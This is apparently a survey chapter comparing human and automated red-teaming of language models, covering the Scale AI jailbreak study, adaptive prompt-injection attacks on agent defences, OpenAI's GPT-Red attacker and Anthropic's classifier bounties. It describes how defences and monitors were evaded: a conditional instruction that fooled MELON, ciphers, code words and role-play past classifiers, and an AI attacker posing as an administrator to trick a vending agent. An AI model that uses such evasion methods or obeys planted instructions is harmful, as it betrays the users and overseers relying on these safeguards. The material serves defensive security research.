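Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of capable attackers had shrunk. Gray Swan sells red-teaming services, so it benefits if customers think skilled attackers are scarce. But Fredrikson also said that an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. Gray Swan benefits from that claim too, because its contests need new entrants.

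The available numbers are inconclusive. The Arena's chat community hasn't shrunk, which Fredrikson attributes to Gray Swan's efforts to keep people engaged, but joining a chat channel doesn't show that someone can break a model. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied drew 464 participants, fewer than the 631 in the 2024 championship. This fits Fredrikson's claim, but the two contests had different tasks, and people may have had other reasons for skipping the later one. The number of people able to break the best models could also fall simply because the models have become harder to break.

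## Human and automated attacks on the same defences

Researchers who design a defence usually test it with automated attacks because skilled human attackers are expensive. Li and colleagues estimate that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than the usual automated attacks. In August 2024, they compared the two and found that defences that stop automated attacks often don't stop people.

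### Scale AI's comparison

Scale AI's testers tried to get past the four defences described in the previous section and elicit 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. More than half of these behaviours concerned misinformation, cybercrime or other illegal activity. The defences had seemed strong because automated attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time, or never, in their developers' tests.

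If a tester got the model to answer only part of a request within 30 minutes, another tester started over without seeing the earlier attempt. A human reviewer checked each apparent success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third tester tried. GPT-4o then graded the approved attacks, and Li and colleagues discarded any it rated harmless.

They also ran six published automated attacks on the three open-source defences, using the default settings. Four of these, including PAIR, need only the model's output. The other two, GCG and AutoPrompt, also use the model's weights to search for text that makes a harmful answer more likely. All six use a single message. The table gives the share of behaviours that the human and automated attacks each elicited. The pooled column counts a behaviour if any of the six automated attacks elicited it.

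| Defence | Human testers | Best single program | Six programs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR (circuit breakers) | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT (training with a disturbed internal state) | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA (training to refuse partway through) | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET (closed-source, with circuit breakers) | 70.4% | Not tested | 0%, from another paper |

On the three open-source defences, people succeeded more often than the pooled programs, by 20 to 65 percentage points. The programs' results were also a poor guide to which defence was better. RR and LAT looked almost equally strong against the programs, but people broke RR on about half of the behaviours and LAT on three-quarters. The difficulty of a request also differed between people and programs. Harassment and bullying, for example, were harder for the programs.

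The CYGNET row is weaker evidence. Li and colleagues took the 0% from the paper that introduced CYGNET, which used the same behaviours but possibly a different system prompt, and they warn against comparing it directly with their own 70.4%. CYGNET's public chat page ends a conversation when the circuit breaker detects harmful content, but the testers used a programming interface that let them continue. The 70.4% counts only the 169 behaviours they elicited before any such detection. Including the 17 they elicited only afterwards would raise the rate to 77.5%.

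### The unlearning test

Li and colleagues also ran the automated attacks against RMU, a defence meant to make a model forget hazardous biology. Human testers broke the defence on 22 of the 43 questions. The automated attacks' combined success rate was 25.6 percentage points lower, which works out to 11 questions broken. The best single automated attack broke five.

Testers had no time limit and could choose which questions to work on. People graded all the answers because the HarmBench grader could not judge technical biology. For these reasons, the success rate is not comparable with the HarmBench figures.

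If RMU had erased the knowledge, no prompt could have brought it back. The testers' results suggest that RMU had partly just made the knowledge harder to reach. A developer who relied on any one of the programs would have seen much less evidence of this, so the programs' failures would have been misleading here too.

### How fair the comparison was

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike things or rest on poor measurements. Scale AI's study differs from a controlled experiment in several ways, some of which favour human attacks and others automated ones.

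The human side had far more money to spend, but the programs could send far more messages. Up to three people could spend half an hour each on a behaviour, while the programs ran on default settings that nobody had tuned to the defences. The human testers' successful conversations averaged about five messages. GCG in its published form takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a 20-token string, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

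More than nine in ten of the successful human attacks took several messages, but the programs could send only one. The study's comparison of people with programs was therefore also a comparison of conversations with single messages. Including Crescendo, an automated attack that uses several messages, would have helped to separate these two differences, but its code was not yet public. Bullwinkel and colleagues later found that automated Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against circuit breakers. This is close to the human result on RR, but the two tests used different requests and counted results differently.

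The human testers saw only the model's replies, while the automated attacks GCG and AutoPrompt could use its weights. However, only the testers could choose among three levels of randomness for the replies.

Differences in grading made the human lead look smaller. GPT-4o screened the automated attacks first, and a person then checked those it flagged. This probably missed few successes, because reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on all 100 replies in a sample it had judged harmless. For the human attacks, GPT-4o was the final filter and rejected between 6% and 12% of those that reviewers had approved. Without that filter, the human success rate on RR would have been about 58% instead of 51.7%.

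Li and colleagues tested all the defences on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and added no guard classifiers. The results therefore provide little evidence of how human and automated attacks would compare on a large commercial model with several layers of protection.

Li and colleagues conclude only that the defences were vulnerable to human attackers in conversation, and that researchers need stronger automated attacks to test them. They say their results do not show that human red-teaming is superior.

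### Programs that adapt to the defence

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to supply those stronger attacks. They object to two common ways of testing a defence: replaying a fixed list of old attacks, which the defence's designers may already have trained it to resist, and running a general-purpose attack program on a small budget without adapting it to the defence. They instead chose an adaptive attack for each of 12 published defences.

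They mostly used two kinds of program. One, the search attack, keeps a varied pool of earlier attempts and shows some of them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes eight new versions at a time. The program tries each version on the target, and another model scores the result from 1 to 10. The best versions go back into the pool, and the search continues for up to 800 queries.

The other program uses reinforcement learning to train the attacker model itself. The model makes five attempts in a session, revising its text after each reply, and runs 32 sessions for each target. Training then makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. The model also receives the part of the defence's paper that explains how the defence works.

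The search attack targeted agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark where an agent handles office tasks such as email and travel bookings while an attacker plants text in the material it reads. The table compares the search attack with a fixed injection that comes with AgentDojo. Each figure is the share of test cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's task.

| Defence | What it does | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search attack | GPT-5 Mini: search attack |
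|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text is trusted and which is not | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Detects injections with a classifier | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections with a classifier | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | Detects injections with a classifier | 26% | 94% | 75% |
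| Model Armor | Detects injections with Google's own filter | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the search attack broke the undefended model in three-quarters of cases. A developer who ran only the fixed attack would have concluded that the undefended model was safe.

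Nasr and colleagues conclude that Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching add no protection to an undefended model. This fits the Gemini results, but Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. That drop may be partly luck, since the results of the search vary a good deal between runs. PIGuard held up better than the other detectors, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a defence.

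MELON is a defence that runs the agent once normally, and once with only a request to summarise the material it has read. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction to take it probably came from the material and not from the user. The search attack got past MELON with a conditional instruction. For a harmless example, a restaurant's web page might tell an agent to order a pineapple unless it is only writing a summary. The agent would order the pineapple in the normal run but not in the summary run, so MELON would not flag the order. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, the attack succeeded 76% of the time when the search program had no information about MELON, and 95% when it had an exact description of how MELON worked.

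The remaining defences did no better. Fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data, failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tested. RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt, let through 98% of HarmBench attacks, and circuit breakers let through all of them. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while it processes suspicious text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. The attacker model learned to redefine the user's task in a way that still let the detector repeat the key, and got the target to do a different task with more than 80% accuracy.

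Automated attackers can also score well without testing the defence. When the aim was to make a StruQ model output a certain phrase, the attacker model learned to repeat the phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

### A contest on the same defences

Nasr and colleagues also ran a human contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It covered five of the defences: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, PromptGuard, Protect AI and MELON. Participants attacked ten target models, counting the same model with different reasoning settings separately.

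For each defence, the organisers picked one ordinary task and one attacker's task from AgentDojo, then set the same challenge with and without the defence. Entrants wrote the text the agent would come across and could watch its reasoning and actions as it worked. They did not know which models they were attacking, or that some had extra defences.

As in HackAPrompt, the scoring rewarded short attacks. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens submitted. Each challenge also had a $200 prize for the shortest successful attack, and its holder could lose it to another entrant who found a shorter one. The top overall prize was $8,000.

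Humans also faced a stricter test. To score, they had to make the agent carry out the attacker's task and still complete the user's, while the programs only had to achieve the attacker's task. For the main results, Nasr and colleagues applied the looser standard to human attacks too. But entrants had written their prompts to pass the stricter test, and had also been shortening them, so the results probably understate what they could have done.

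The participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. They also produced 123 successful attacks against the detectors, even under the strictest setting.

The success rates per attempt are harder to interpret. The published results contain 30 pairs of challenges that use the same model and tasks, one with a defence and one without. In 17 of the pairs, the success rate was higher with the defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, it rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting. So many defences are unlikely to have made the models weaker. An entrant who has found a working attack will submit it repeatedly in shorter forms, so a challenge can have a high success rate because people spent a long time refining attacks that already worked. MELON is the exception, with lower success rates in five of its six pairs.

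Nasr and colleagues also say that participants defeated every challenge, but their results show a 0.0% success rate for GPT-5 with the Protect AI detector and even without it. A few successes among thousands of attempts could round down to zero, or the tables may be based on the stricter test and the claim on the looser one.

### A crowd, a person and a program

The contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded on each, while the search attack succeeded on 20 (69%). The contestants as a group also needed fewer queries to reach a given success rate.

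However, the 100% figure is for the whole crowd counted as a single attacker. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of breaking a defence, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The search attack had only one run per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have improved its results considerably.

Three people attempted all 29 scenarios, which allows a fairer comparison. The best succeeded on 75%, only about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. They may have put more effort into some scenarios than others, and three people are too few to show what a typical expert can do. But the result suggests much of the crowd's lead came from its size and variety, rather than from each member being better than the program.

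However, the humans weren't told about the defences, while the search attack received the detectors' confidence scores as well as their decisions. An attacker who sees a score fall from 0.9 to 0.6 knows that a change is helping, even if the detector still blocks the message. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human red-teamers exactly which defences are in place.

Human and automated attackers seemed to use similar methods. The search attack tried encodings, several languages, unusual formats and fake system messages, all of which people had used before. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy on a quick inspection. The program's main advantage was that it could keep varying known ideas after a person would have become bored.

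### Whether people still lead

The Scale AI study and *The Attacker Moves Second* both tested circuit breakers and used HarmBench. Together with the Crescendo result, they show roughly how much the choice of program matters.

| Attack on a model with circuit breakers | Success rate | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| Six standard programs pooled (Li and colleagues) | 8.3% | Behaviours |
| Human testers (Li and colleagues) | 51.7% | Behaviours |
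| Automated Crescendo (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 54.2% | Attempts |
| Reinforcement learning (Nasr and colleagues) | 100% | Behaviours, with many attempts each |

The reinforcement-learning attack had far more attempts than Scale AI's testers. It was also designed with knowledge of how the defence worked and could use the model's word probabilities, so the last row doesn't prove that a program is the better attacker under equal conditions. But it does show that automated attacks can do better against this defence than the 2024 programs, which nobody had adapted to it.

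The best evidence of a program overtaking human attackers is GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI announced in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how they trained it by self-play. GPT-Red earned a reward when it got an injection past a defending model, and the defenders earned one for resisting the injection and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. Its training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of one of its recent GPT-5 models.

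The researchers then tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the 2025 competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. They removed the human participants' text and had GPT-Red write its own, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

The 13% human success rate is far below the 100% in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, largely because the two studies seem to count success differently. Wallace and colleagues refer to average success rates, which would include attacks by beginners and weaker entrants, whereas the 100% counts a scenario as broken if anyone in the crowd succeeded. GPT-Red could also test and revise its attacks on the target before submitting one. And although the scenarios were new to GPT-Red, GPT-5.1 may not have been, since OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a range of earlier models.

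The same test also suggests that automated attackers, much like people, gain a lot from probing a target and seeing how it responds. GPT-5.5, which lacks GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without trying it out, and much better when it could query the target. In a separate experiment, an attacker model that saw the results of its earlier attempts beat one that made the same number of independent attempts.

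GPT-Red may also be more inventive than earlier programs. It learned to plant text that imitates the target's private reasoning, exploiting a weakness that Ye and colleagues found around the same time. It attacked a real vending-machine business that an AI agent ran in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also got another customer's order cancelled.

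OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model was below 4%. The saved human attacks all failed, apart from one that the grader had wrongly marked as a success. But those human attacks were a fixed set written before GPT-5.6 existed, and Nasr and colleagues warn against this kind of test. People attacking GPT-5.6 directly could study its replies and might do better.

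In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) used both people and programs to attack a defence that turns outside text into a picture before the model reads it. The idea is that models have learned to obey written text but treat pictures mainly as something to describe. The researchers paid seven experts about $20,000 for 144 hours of attacks on AgentDojo banking tasks, and also ran two adaptive programs. The experts submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model, with or without the defence.

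For their main results, Zhang and colleagues pooled all the attacks and counted a task as broken if any of them worked. The defence cut the attack success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 97.6% to 9.5%, but on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite only from 100% to 97.8%. Pooling gives a more demanding test than human or automated attacks alone, because an attack that a person found on one model can succeed on another model the person never tried. It doesn't show whether the experts or the programs were better.

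Wallace and colleagues say their result does not make GPT-Red universally better than human red-teamers, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it has not generated. Their comparison fixed the goals and the place for the malicious text in advance, so nobody had to decide what to attack. GPT-Red's lead on prompt injections also may not carry over to multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, because it has had less training on these and Scale AI's testers specialised in them.

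## Bounties against classifier-guarded models

Most of the jailbreak tests described so far targeted models without separate guard classifiers. Since 2024 Anthropic has paid people to attack models that have them, and it has redesigned its classifiers several times in response. The results show which tactics got through and how much a claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on the bounty's rules.

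### The 2024 prototype

In the 2024 bounty, entrants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier screened their messages, and another screened the model's reply as it appeared and could cut it off partway. Anthropic told entrants how the system worked and, for most of the programme, let them revise a report once after learning which of its answers had passed.

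About 800 people applied. Anthropic had another Claude model score the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Anthropic used message logs and a survey to estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The "over 3,000 hours" in its announcements is the low end of that range.

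Entrants submitted 113 reports. None got all ten questions answered, even at half the detail that a helpful-only model would give, though nine reports got more than six answered at that standard. When Anthropic required the same detail as a helpful-only model, no report got more than five answered, and the best entrant got six across all their reports. Rewards rose with the number of questions answered, so Anthropic still paid out $95,000.

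One report did seem to contain all ten answers, but this was because a software error let the model write up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the reply. Anthropic therefore did not count the report against the classifiers, although information released through a bug would be just as useful to a criminal.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict to use. The bounty therefore showed only that classifiers could resist a few thousand hours of attacks if their developer accepted that many false alarms.

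Anthropic also tested a random 10% of the entrants' prompts on several versions of the model to find out which layer of protection mattered most. The prompts drew harmful answers 16% of the time from a helpful-only model and 14% of the time from one with refusal training, so refusal training did very little against them. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and then adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The helpful-only figure is low, probably because entrants had reworded the questions so heavily that even an unprotected model often gave a harmless answer.

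### The public demo

Anthropic then built a usable version by training the classifiers on many more examples of harmless content, adjusting their thresholds, and basing them on a smaller model. This version refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than a model without classifiers, and it cost 23.7% more to run. In Anthropic's automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. No single technique in the test got all the forbidden questions answered.

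From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a classifier-guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and roughly 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days.

One of the four winners, a two-person team, had a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's method was borderline universal because it needed substantial changes for some questions and worked on the last one only when the entrant supplied parts of the answer. The remaining two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 two days into the demo and paid the four winners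 a total of $55,000.

The most successful tactics were ciphers and encodings, role-play, harmless code words for dangerous chemicals, and prompt injection. Anthropic has not said which winner used which tactic.

Participants in the demo spent fewer hours than those in the 2024 bounty and still broke the system. The lower refusal rate is one likely reason. But the demo also had eight questions instead of ten, covered only chemical weapons, and let participants check their answers as often as they liked, so it is hard to say how much the looser classifiers contributed.

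### Reading the request and reply together

In January 2026 Anthropic published results from bounty rounds on four designs. The first still had separate input and output classifiers. Entrants found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities" in about 695,000 queries. Anthropic uses this term for attacks that get at least six of the eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 were universal jailbreaks, meaning they got all eight questions answered at that standard. Entrants reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find.

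Separate input and output classifiers were weak against code words. The output classifier did not receive the request that explained the code, and the input classifier could not always determine whether the code was part of a harmless game. Anthropic therefore replaced them with a single exchange classifier, which checks the user's message first, then checks the reply in batches as the model writes it, each time together with the message. This also helps against requests split into fragments, because the model tends to reassemble them as it replies.

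In the next round, entrants found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. One, a universal jailbreak, took 100 hours to find. The exchange classifier had made successful attacks rarer, and perhaps harder to find, but entrants could still get past it.

Some of the improvement may have come from changes other than checking prompts and replies together. The exchange classifier was Anthropic's input classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, reused without special training for the new job. The old output classifier was smaller than Haiku 3.5, so a more capable model was now checking the replies. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4, though Anthropic thinks this made little difference because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

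### A cheap first check

Using a larger model to read every reply increased the compute needed to run the classifiers by 50%. Anthropic next introduced a two-stage cascade to reduce this compute, not to counter a new tactic. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which blocks them or lets them through. A false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check, so the small classifier can use a very low threshold for flagging exchanges without annoying users.

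In Anthropic's version, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second and passed roughly 10% of traffic to it. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about 0.43 units (1/3 + 0.1 × 1), and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade reduced the system's compute use by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier.

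The drawback is that an attack the first classifier misses never reaches the second. Anthropic set the first classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from its own earlier tests, but a new kind of attack might look quite different.

Entrants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, and none was universal. However, Anthropic says in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty results alone would therefore have made the system look more secure than it was. The experts' success also suggests that the best attackers may be people using automated tools, and a contest between humans and automated attacks can miss that combination.

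### Probes inside the model

The newest of the four designs replaces the small classifier with a probe that reads the guarded model's internal state. The model already computes this state to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic calculates that a probe for an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

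Probes may also work better on disguised text, because they use the guarded model's internal representation of it. Anthropic argues that an attacker can write a message that changes the model's output but will find it much harder to control its internal state.

Training the probe raised a problem that the crime-novel chatbot can illustrate. Suppose a reply describes a family breakfast for three paragraphs and then reveals that Mabel is the murderer. The training data labels the whole exchange as harmful, so the probe might learn to treat breakfast as suspicious. Anthropic deals with this in two steps. It averages the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm. It then gives each position in the text a training weight proportional to

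e^z,

where z is the averaged score. A position with a score of 2 therefore counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4 (e⁶ ≈ 403). The breakfast, which scores low, has almost no effect on training, while a high score in a harmless exchange brings a heavy penalty.

Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges that red-teamers had written to try to get harmful answers. It did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone. But these were saved attacks that nobody had aimed at the probe. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

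In the finished system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier. The final score weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. In the bounty round, entrants sent about 198,000 queries over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which was not universal.

| Design | Model it guarded | Queries | High-risk findings | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused | Cost of classifiers (first design = 100) |
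|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic says the newest system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% less than the 0.38% it reported for its original classifiers a year earlier. The exchange classifier and the cascade refused slightly fewer harmless queries than the newest system does, so the main benefit of the last redesign was that it needs much less compute.

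### How much the redesigns helped

The first design in the table had 18.7 high-risk findings per million queries. The newest had 5.1, but that figure is based on a single finding in 198,000 queries, so the apparent improvement could be due to luck. At the first design's rate, that many queries would have produced 3.7 findings on average. If each query had the same small and independent chance of success, there would be about a 12% chance of getting one finding or none. Allowing for luck in the first design's count as well raises this to about 15%.

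The evidence is better for the three newer designs taken together. They had eight findings in 993,000 queries; at the first design's rate, they would have had 18.6. Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in their favour between 4% and 5% of the time. All three read the request and reply together, which probably helped, but there are too few findings to rank them.

Even these calculations are generous, because queries in a bounty are not independent. Someone who finds a working attack can develop several versions of it, and the count could change considerably if one very good entrant joined or left.

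Anthropic also changed the rules before testing the last two designs. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave entrants sample questions with the rubrics used to mark them. These changes probably led to better attacks. Anthropic also stopped giving entrants limited credit and let them query the model for free. Entrants may be less careful with free queries, which would lower findings per query even if the defence was no better.

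The times taken to find attacks are also hard to compare. Anthropic points out that the fastest high-risk finding took 30 hours on the newest design, longer than on any of the others. But that design had only one such finding, and the fastest of 13 is likely to be quicker than a single one even if the attacks are equally hard to find.

### How scoring steers attackers

Entrants are paid for answers that score well, which are not always the ones most useful to a criminal. Anthropic built each question's rubric by having a helpful-only model answer the question several times and another model list the key points that most of the answers shared. A grading model then marked the entrants' answers against the rubric, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average helpful-only answer.

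A similar bounty for the crime-novel chatbot could have a rubric that includes Mabel, the library, the candlestick, midnight and the missing will. An entrant could ask for a long, detailed guide to the characters, rooms and objects in the book. The reply would mention most of the key points and might well pass, even though a reader would not know who killed whom.

In the 2024 bounty, Anthropic found that the highest-scoring reports mainly used benign paraphrase and padding. Benign paraphrase replaced a dangerous request with a vaguer, harmless-sounding one. Padding drew out very long replies so that more of the key points would appear. In one case, the answer to a paraphrased question scored 8 out of 12, while an unguarded model's answer to the real question scored 10. Anthropic's researchers judged the answer to the paraphrased question to be less useful for causing harm.

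Anthropic concludes that entrants mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. The company has an interest in explaining successful attacks this way, and outsiders can't check most of the answers. But the stricter marking supports its view, since no report matched the unguarded model's detail on more than five questions. None of the successful reports used well-known universal jailbreaks such as God-Mode, which keep the harmful request explicit.

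The stricter results may understate what entrants could have done. Anthropic paid the same for an answer with half the detail as for one with all of it, so entrants who reached half had little reason to continue. In the later rounds, Anthropic multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each additional answer with at least 75% of the detail. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that worked on only a few questions, which gave entrants with a narrow method more reason to look for a broader one than to submit it.

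Anthropic says the sample rubrics improved reports by making it clearer what counted as a harmful answer. The rubrics may also steer entrants, because they show what sort of detail the grader rewards. This could encourage padding, although the bonus for more detailed answers makes it harder to profit from vague ones.

Graders can also miss successful attacks, especially when the answer is in code. In the February 2025 demo, the grading model refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of submissions for the fourth question. Anthropic later calculated that fixing the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Most of the people affected had resubmitted their answers.

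### Feedback and fixes

Participants learned from the demo's grader almost immediately whether an answer was good enough. A criminal with no expertise would have to follow the instructions to find out, which could take weeks and might be dangerous. Fast feedback makes an attacker's search much more efficient, as it did in the automated attacks in the previous section.

Anthropic also kept the classifiers unchanged during the demo, so a trick that worked early on would still work later. In a real product, the company could investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers and update its defences when it finds a new attack. An attacker might then lose a partly developed method before getting it to work on every question.

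In both respects the demo was easier than a real attack, but in other ways a bounty can make a defence look stronger than it is. Entrants stop when the programme ends or when the reward no longer justifies the effort, while a determined group could continue for months. Some skilled people will not take part because of the secrecy rules or because Anthropic does not select them. Their absence can matter a lot, since experts outside the bounty did break the cascade.

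### What partial answers are worth

A jailbreak that gets answers to only some questions, or gets only vague answers, could still help someone build a weapon. Anthropic used a simple probability model to estimate how much. It assumed that the project has N independent steps, all of which must succeed, and that an attacker has a 95% chance of completing a step with a detailed answer and a 50% chance with half the detail.

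For the guarded system, Anthropic used the results of its best entrant in 2024, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. It assumed that an attacker would get a detailed answer for 60% of steps and half the detail for the other 40%. The chance of getting a detailed answer at every step would be 0.6ᴺ, but that is not the chance of completing the project, because a partial answer is sometimes enough. The chance of completing one step is

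0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77,

so the chance of completing all N steps is 0.77ᴺ, compared with 0.95ᴺ for someone with an unguarded model.

| Number of steps | Chance of success, unguarded | Chance of success, guarded | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 27% | 3 times |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 8 times |
| 20 | 36% | 0.5% | 67 times |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% | 36,000 times |

Anthropic reports a roughly 100,000-fold reduction for 50 steps, but its stated assumptions give about 36,000-fold. The difference hardly matters, because the result depends far more on the number of steps and on whether the attacker can recover from mistakes.

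If an attacker can tell when a step has failed and retry it once with the same chance of success, the chance of completing the step rises to 94.7% with the guarded model (1 − 0.23²) and 99.75% with the unguarded one. Over 50 steps, the safeguards then reduce the chance of success by a factor of only 13. This probably understates the safeguards' effect, because someone who failed for lack of information would often fail again for the same reason. But Anthropic acknowledges that people could recover from some errors by asking further questions, and describes its multi-step calculation as an illustration, not an estimate.

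The model is also hard to reconcile with the bounty's threshold. A universal jailbreak that gave exactly half the usual detail would earn a large reward, but under Anthropic's assumptions it would give an attacker only a 50% chance of success at each step, compared with 77% for the partly successful attacks in the table. If the assumptions are roughly right, a jailbreak that gives full detail on most questions could be more dangerous than one that gives half the detail on all of them.

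### Other developers' models in 2026

Recent tests of OpenAI's models suggest expert attackers can still find universal jailbreaks for some of the best-defended systems. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the same finding.

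OpenAI put much more effort into defending the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that automated searches for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, and that the safeguards against cyber misuse block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, with some inconvenience to legitimate users. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test without these outer safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its recent predecessors, so any large improvement in protection must come mainly from the classifiers and monitoring around the model.

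The security vendor Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* summarises the system card as saying that the institute's testers still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked during long tasks such as looking for software flaws, and did not seem to make the model worse at public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them. This stops those particular attacks, but it doesn't show that the same testers would fail if they tried again.

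A test by the nonprofit FAR.AI seems at first to contradict this. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how researchers collected more than 60 published jailbreak techniques and wrote software to combine them. They tested each of four models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or cybersecurity.

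| Model | From 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert-guided combinations | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

If each combination of techniques is counted only once, 77% of the expert-guided attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Human judgement about which techniques to combine therefore helped a lot on Grok, even though software did the rest. Neither approach worked on the two strongest models.

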